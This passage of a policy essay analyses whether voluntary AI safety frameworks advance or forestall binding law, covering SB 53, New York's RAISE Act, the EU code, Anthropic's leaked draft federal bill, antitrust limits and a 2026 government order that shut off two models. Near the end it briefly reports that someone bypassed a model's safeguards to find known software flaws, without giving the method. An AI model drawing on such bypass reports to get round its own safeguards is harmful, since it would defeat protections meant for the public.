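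A listing also makes it riskier to mislead people about safety. Under American securities law, investors can sue a public company over materially false statements, and regulators can punish the company. If Anthropic told investors that its safeguards worked when it knew they didn't, it could face claims for investors' losses as well as criticism from researchers. But the law covers only statements that matter to the share price, and a company can often satisfy it by disclosing a danger without reducing it.

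The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and can do so without losing their controlling vote. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from growth, but not necessarily their wish for it, because a founder who plans to spend the money on good causes can do more good if the shares are worth more. The same is true of the public benefit fund that holds 5 per cent of the stock. The founders and the people running the fund therefore have a charitable reason to want Anthropic to win, the same reason Zarkesh found so hard to question while working there.

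## Do voluntary safety practices lead to binding rules or delay them?

Voluntary practices can help a law pass, because a firm that already meets a standard may gain when its rivals have to meet it too. They can also prevent a law, because people who see an industry behaving better have less reason to demand one. Both have happened in other industries. Whether a law passes matters a great deal in AI, because competition alone puts little pressure on the least careful developers.

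### Firms that gain from stricter laws

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described what he called the California effect. Congress had let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and Californians bought too many cars for manufacturers to ignore the state. Once manufacturers had designed cleaner cars for California, selling them elsewhere cost less than designing new ones. Other states adopted California's limits, and in 1990 Congress moved the national limits closer to them. The effect also reached Europe. German carmakers that exported to the United States already knew how to build cars with catalytic converters, so they had less to fear from strict European limits than the French and Italian makers of small cars.

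The California effect starts with a law rather than voluntary action. A developer that hopes for a race to the top is more like the German carmakers, who could support a stricter rule at home because they were already able to meet it.

DuPont is the best-known example of a company that came to support regulation it had opposed. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It then opposed regulation for a decade, and cut back its research on substitutes when new rules began to look less likely in the early 1980s. In 1986 it began to support international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont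 was still telling American senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel led by NASA reported serious ozone loss, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

Historians disagree about why DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that its motive was commercial. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, and a ban would force customers to buy more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. Edward Parson, in a 2003 history of the ozone treaties, rejected the popular story that the company had a secret lead in substitutes. He argued that the science had become more worrying and that American producers feared their own government would regulate them while their European competitors carried on. The two explanations overlap, since a company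 that expects a national law has a commercial reason to want an international one. On either account, DuPont acted only when a law looked likely, and its 1975 promise had not made it act sooner.

### How voluntary action weakens the demand for law

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled the opposite effect in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Their starting point is that the public has to spend time and money to get a law passed. The model has three steps:

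1. Firms decide how far to clean up voluntarily.
2. The public sees this and decides whether to pay the cost of organising a campaign.
3. If it does, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how strict the law is.

Firms can look ahead to the third step and do just enough in the first to make a campaign not worth the trouble.

Suppose that a level of safety s, between 0 and 10, is worth 20s − s² to the public, so that each improvement is worth less than the one before. A campaign would cost the public 20 and produce a law that sets safety at 6, which is worth 84. If firms do nothing, the public gains 64 by campaigning, so it does. But if firms voluntarily set safety at 4, which is worth 64, the law would add only 20, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The public then doesn't campaign, and the firms avoid the stricter law.

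How much firms offer voluntarily depends on how easily people can organise. If a campaign costs 9, firms have to offer 5. If it costs 33, they can offer 3, and if it costs more than 84, they need not offer anything. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Firms cut their releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

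Forestalling a law in this way need not hurt anyone. In the example, the public ends up with 64 whether it campaigns or not, and the firms save money. But this result depends on firms keeping their word. If they later let safety slip to 2, which is worth 36, a new campaign would gain the public 48 before the cost of organising. If that cost has risen to 50, nobody will campaign, and the public is left with 36 instead of the 64 it would have had by insisting on a law. Broken commitments are a realistic worry in AI, since Anthropic's old promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years.

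The safety leader may also want the law to be weak. In the two-firm model of competition on quality, a strict minimum standard would cut the leader's profit by forcing its rival to offer quality closer to its own. Stefan Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell showed in 2000 that if the leader commits to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator may choose a weaker standard, which leaves society worse off. So although a leader gains from a law that mainly raises its rivals' costs, it may lose if the law makes their products as safe as its own.

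Experiments suggest that people respond to voluntary action as the first model predicts. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, the groups whose demands produce environmental laws. They recruited the activists with help from the conservation society Audubon. Learning about fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. This is most surprising for the officials and activists, who might be expected to notice how modest the programmes were.

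The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a race to the top will lead to legislation, because demand for a law may weaken as more rivals follow the leader. Most of the leading American developers signed the White House accord of September 2026, which makes it the kind of programme that should have the largest effect.

In apparent contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019) concluded from two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs that public support for legislation could increase when companies announced a change. The results can be reconciled because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what the companies were already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that would go much further. Voluntary action may therefore build support for a law that requires the same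 practices and reduce support for a stricter one.

### From safety frameworks to state and European law

The first laws on frontier AI fit that pattern. In 2024 California's legislature passed a demanding bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and it would have let the state sue developers who were not taking reasonable care, even before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked for amendments that would have the state act mainly after a disaster, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs." OpenAI opposed the bill and said that such rules should be federal. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which largely requires developers to publish the kind of safety framework most of them already had.

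New York's RAISE Act became milder in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

The European Union first passed a binding law, the AI Act, and then asked independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how developers of general-purpose models could comply. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must show by other means that they meet the law's requirements.

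| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Developers of models with "systemic risk," presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
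| Use of outside evaluators | Must disclose whether it used them | Must disclose whether it used them | Required, with some exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

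SB 53 does add to what developers were already doing. It requires them to follow the framework they publish, report serious incidents to the state, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. But the law sets no limit on acceptable risk, and the state can't use it to stop a release. In the EU, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

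The American fines are tiny relative to Anthropic's revenue, which was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $1 million roughly every 12 minutes. A European fine of 3 per cent of the same revenue would be about $1 billion.

Making frameworks binding also gave developers a reason to promise less in them. Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing the "frontier compliance framework" that Calvin criticised, and kept its RSP as a voluntary document. Amodei argues that the company needs flexibility, which is reasonable, since a company will be reluctant to experiment with ambitious commitments if it can be fined for revising them. But the law now holds Anthropic only to the less ambitious of its two documents, and in February 2026 the company was able to drop its promise to pause without changing the document the law covers.

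In their own statements, Anthropic and OpenAI differed on state legislation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Amodei wrote in his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, that the company had argued for a stronger version. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he also claims some credit for New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared OpenAI duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let a company comply in California without meeting the state's own rules. Both companies supported the RAISE Act once it was in its milder form.

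All the leading American developers except Meta signed at least part of the EU code. Google signed but warned that the AI Act could slow European AI, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. In the United States, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund a political group that campaigns against state regulation of AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports safety rules.

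A version of the California effect also applies here. A framework published for Californians is available to everyone, so SB 53 in practice sets a national rule on disclosure. The effect is weaker for other duties, because a developer could send incident reports only to the states that require them, or keep a model out of Europe. SB 53's framework rule also doesn't apply to a developer with revenue below $500 million, however dangerous its model is.

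Voluntary frameworks don't seem to have prevented a law in any of these places. They gave legislators a ready-made text that the industry could accept after stricter bills had failed. Without the frameworks, California might have passed nothing in 2025, or it might have passed something closer to SB 1047. People who think voluntary action delays strong rules worry about the second possibility, which nobody can rule out.

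### The federal contest of 2026

Federal pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, has threatened all of these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for years. President Trump nevertheless signed an order that December directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. By Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's reasoning, pre-emption without a strong federal standard would make a law extremely hard to pass, and firms would have less reason to volunteer anything.

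In his June essay, Amodei argued that the disclosure laws he had supported were no longer enough. He had backed them because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed the worst ones. Now he wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

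Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published the same day, gives the details. The proposed rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report every six months. Readers of the public version should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. Anthropic's own evidence on AI research is heavily redacted and would have trouble meeting that standard.

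The framework also deals with the weaknesses of audits that companies pay for. To prevent "evaluator shopping," in which a company looks for the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. A common fund could pay the evaluators. Both features resemble those of the system that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. Anthropic said that Congress should pre-empt state laws only narrowly, and only if it enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures.

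In his September essay, Amodei went further and urged democratic governments and companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. OpenAI also called for common technical standards that month. Such standards could settle how developers test their models, but they aren't binding until a law or contract requires them. In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

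Between those two essays, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company told reporters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, but the terms summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) are noticeably weaker than those proposals.

| | June framework | Draft bill leaked in October |
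|---|---|---|
| When the government could stop a model | Several options, including when an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe or when the evaluation was inadequate | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Dangers that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes these worse | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
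| Who pays evaluators | Government or pooled funding suggested | Developers may, if payment doesn't depend on the results |
| State laws | Displaced narrowly, and only by a very strong federal law | Displaced in part, apparently including state powers to block dangerous models |

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes the phrase "viscerally angry," and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company, long seen as the safety-minded one, was now on the defensive. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation just when Congress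 was unusually willing to act. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

A weak law can forestall a strong one more effectively than voluntary action can. If a company breaks a voluntary promise, states can still legislate, but once Congress has pre-empted them, only Congress can respond, and it rarely returns to a subject quickly.

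Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics a few days after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft was a starting point for discussion with a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said it already left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserved lawsuits under state common law, and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress will support an AI safety law only if it limits regulation somewhere, so a bill without pre-emption might have no chance.

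That last point is the best defence of the draft, because Anthropic needs votes from people who disagree with it and might get nothing if it offered only its ideal law. But negotiators usually start by asking for more than they expect to get. Mowshowitz objects that by opening with a compromise, Anthropic set the upper limit of what Congress would consider.

Cimino also said that the threshold of $1 billion or 50 people came directly from California law. The numbers did, but that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on, and it covers any "foreseeable and material" risk. The draft used them to decide when the government could intervene, and it required the danger to be imminent. Imminence is a much higher bar, especially for loss of control, where the first clear sign of danger might come too late.

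The two sides disagree most about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Cimino compared this with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and said such a substantial power needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz would rather have the model taken down first and let the company challenge the decision afterwards, because an AI catastrophe might be impossible to undo. He notes that even workplace safety officials can get an emergency court order without warning the employer. He also thinks an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information about what is happening inside the company.

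### Do safety rules protect the companies that ask for them?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, usually because it keeps out competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025, and Axios predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring more accusations like this.

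SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture because almost all of its duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, so most of it doesn't apply to a start-up. Amodei made this point in his reply to Sacks. The concern is harder to dismiss for a company that has just grown past the threshold. If complying with all the rules in Anthropic's June framework cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but less than a tenth of 1 per cent for Anthropic. A fixed cost like this gives the largest developers a small advantage over challengers, though training a frontier model already costs far more.

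Open-weight models are a better example for the critics. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign an open letter urging Washington not to restrict these models. Restrictions would help Anthropic directly, because free models take customers from companies that charge for access. But they would help Google and OpenAI in much the same way, and both signed it. There is also a serious safety argument for restrictions, since nobody can recall a published model or stop its users from removing the safeguards.

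Karpf points out that Amodei, who wants to slow the AI race, runs the company that is winning it. How much a limit on the pace of AI would favour Anthropic depends on its form. A ceiling on capability would hurt the leader by letting slower developers catch up, while a limit on how fast each company may improve would keep them all in the same order. Amodei's proposals for speed limits could take either form, so their details will be a better guide to whether they serve Anthropic's interests than the general principle is.

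A company can have both selfish and public-spirited reasons for wanting the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales were supported by both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who could sell more when the shops were shut. The public can judge a proposal by what it would do, whoever benefits. Anthropic's June framework does well by that standard, but the October draft reserved its most generous terms for the developers whose models the government might want to stop.

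### What rivals may agree among themselves

Competitors could in principle agree on safety rules without legislation, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Felstead lists possible forms of cooperation, from testing each other's models and sharing incident reports to a joint pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. These carry very different legal risks. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, which didn't restrict anyone's sales. A joint pause is much closer to an agreement to limit output, which antitrust law is meant to prevent.

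A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself from the law by arguing that competition was dangerous. A court might treat a pause in AI development differently, particularly if it were short and tied to a specific hazard, but few company lawyers would want to risk a test case.

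There are also good reasons to be suspicious of such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an illegal agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to make their cars cleaner than the law required, but they stopped a race to the top by assuring one another that they wouldn't compete by using it fully. AI developers that meet to discuss common safety standards could easily do the same by settling on a level that none of them finds inconvenient.

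Felstead recommends clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on American laws that protect joint research and information sharing. The guidance became less clear in 2024, when the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

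The Supreme Court, however, has long protected companies' joint efforts to influence the government, even when they seek a law that would restrict competition. So developers can jointly ask Congress for a limit on training that might be illegal for them to agree on privately. This gives a safety leader that wants its rivals to slow down a strong reason to seek legislation.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

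On 10 June 2026, Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models. By 15 June, his senior staff were in Washington trying to reverse a government order that had made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's account, which Thompson quotes, the government had used its authority over exports to cut off foreign nationals' access to the models. Anthropic had no way to exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

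The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the method for bypassing Fable's safeguards. It found that other public models could identify the same few software flaws, all already known, without a bypass. White House officials suggested to reporters that Anthropic's leaders were being careless about a real threat to national security. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, because the government had not published its evidence.

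Anthropic's warnings probably made the order more likely. Officials who had believed its April statement about Mythos Preview had good reason to be alarmed when they heard that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a public version. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, the government acted against the company that had talked most about the danger and left similar products on sale. Other developers could conclude that it is wiser to say less. That would weaken the part of Amodei's strategy that relies on frank public accounts of risk.

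But the order also shows a government taking such warnings seriously. Amodei had argued for years that these models could threaten national security, and he could not reasonably expect officials to act on that only when he agreed with them. His June essay did ask for safeguards that this order lacked. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, base its decisions on specific violations rather than its own view of the risk, and face quick court review.

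The order took the models off the market only temporarily. Anthropic was selling Fable again during the summer, and in November it released an updated version, Fable 5.2, to the general public. But the episode affected the debate over legislation. Mowshowitz thinks the sudden shutdown permanently damaged America's relations with its allies and its technology's reputation for reliability, and he cites it as a reason to create a formal procedure. Anthropic's experience in June may also explain why its draft bill made models so hard to block.

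The order also complicates Hashim's claim that the draft would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Cimino said the bill would not replace the government's powers over exports and national security. If that is correct, officials could have used the same power again after the bill passed, without an independent evaluation or having to show that the danger was imminent. The draft's strict requirements would then have restrained the states and the Commerce Department's new power, but not the one power the government had actually used.
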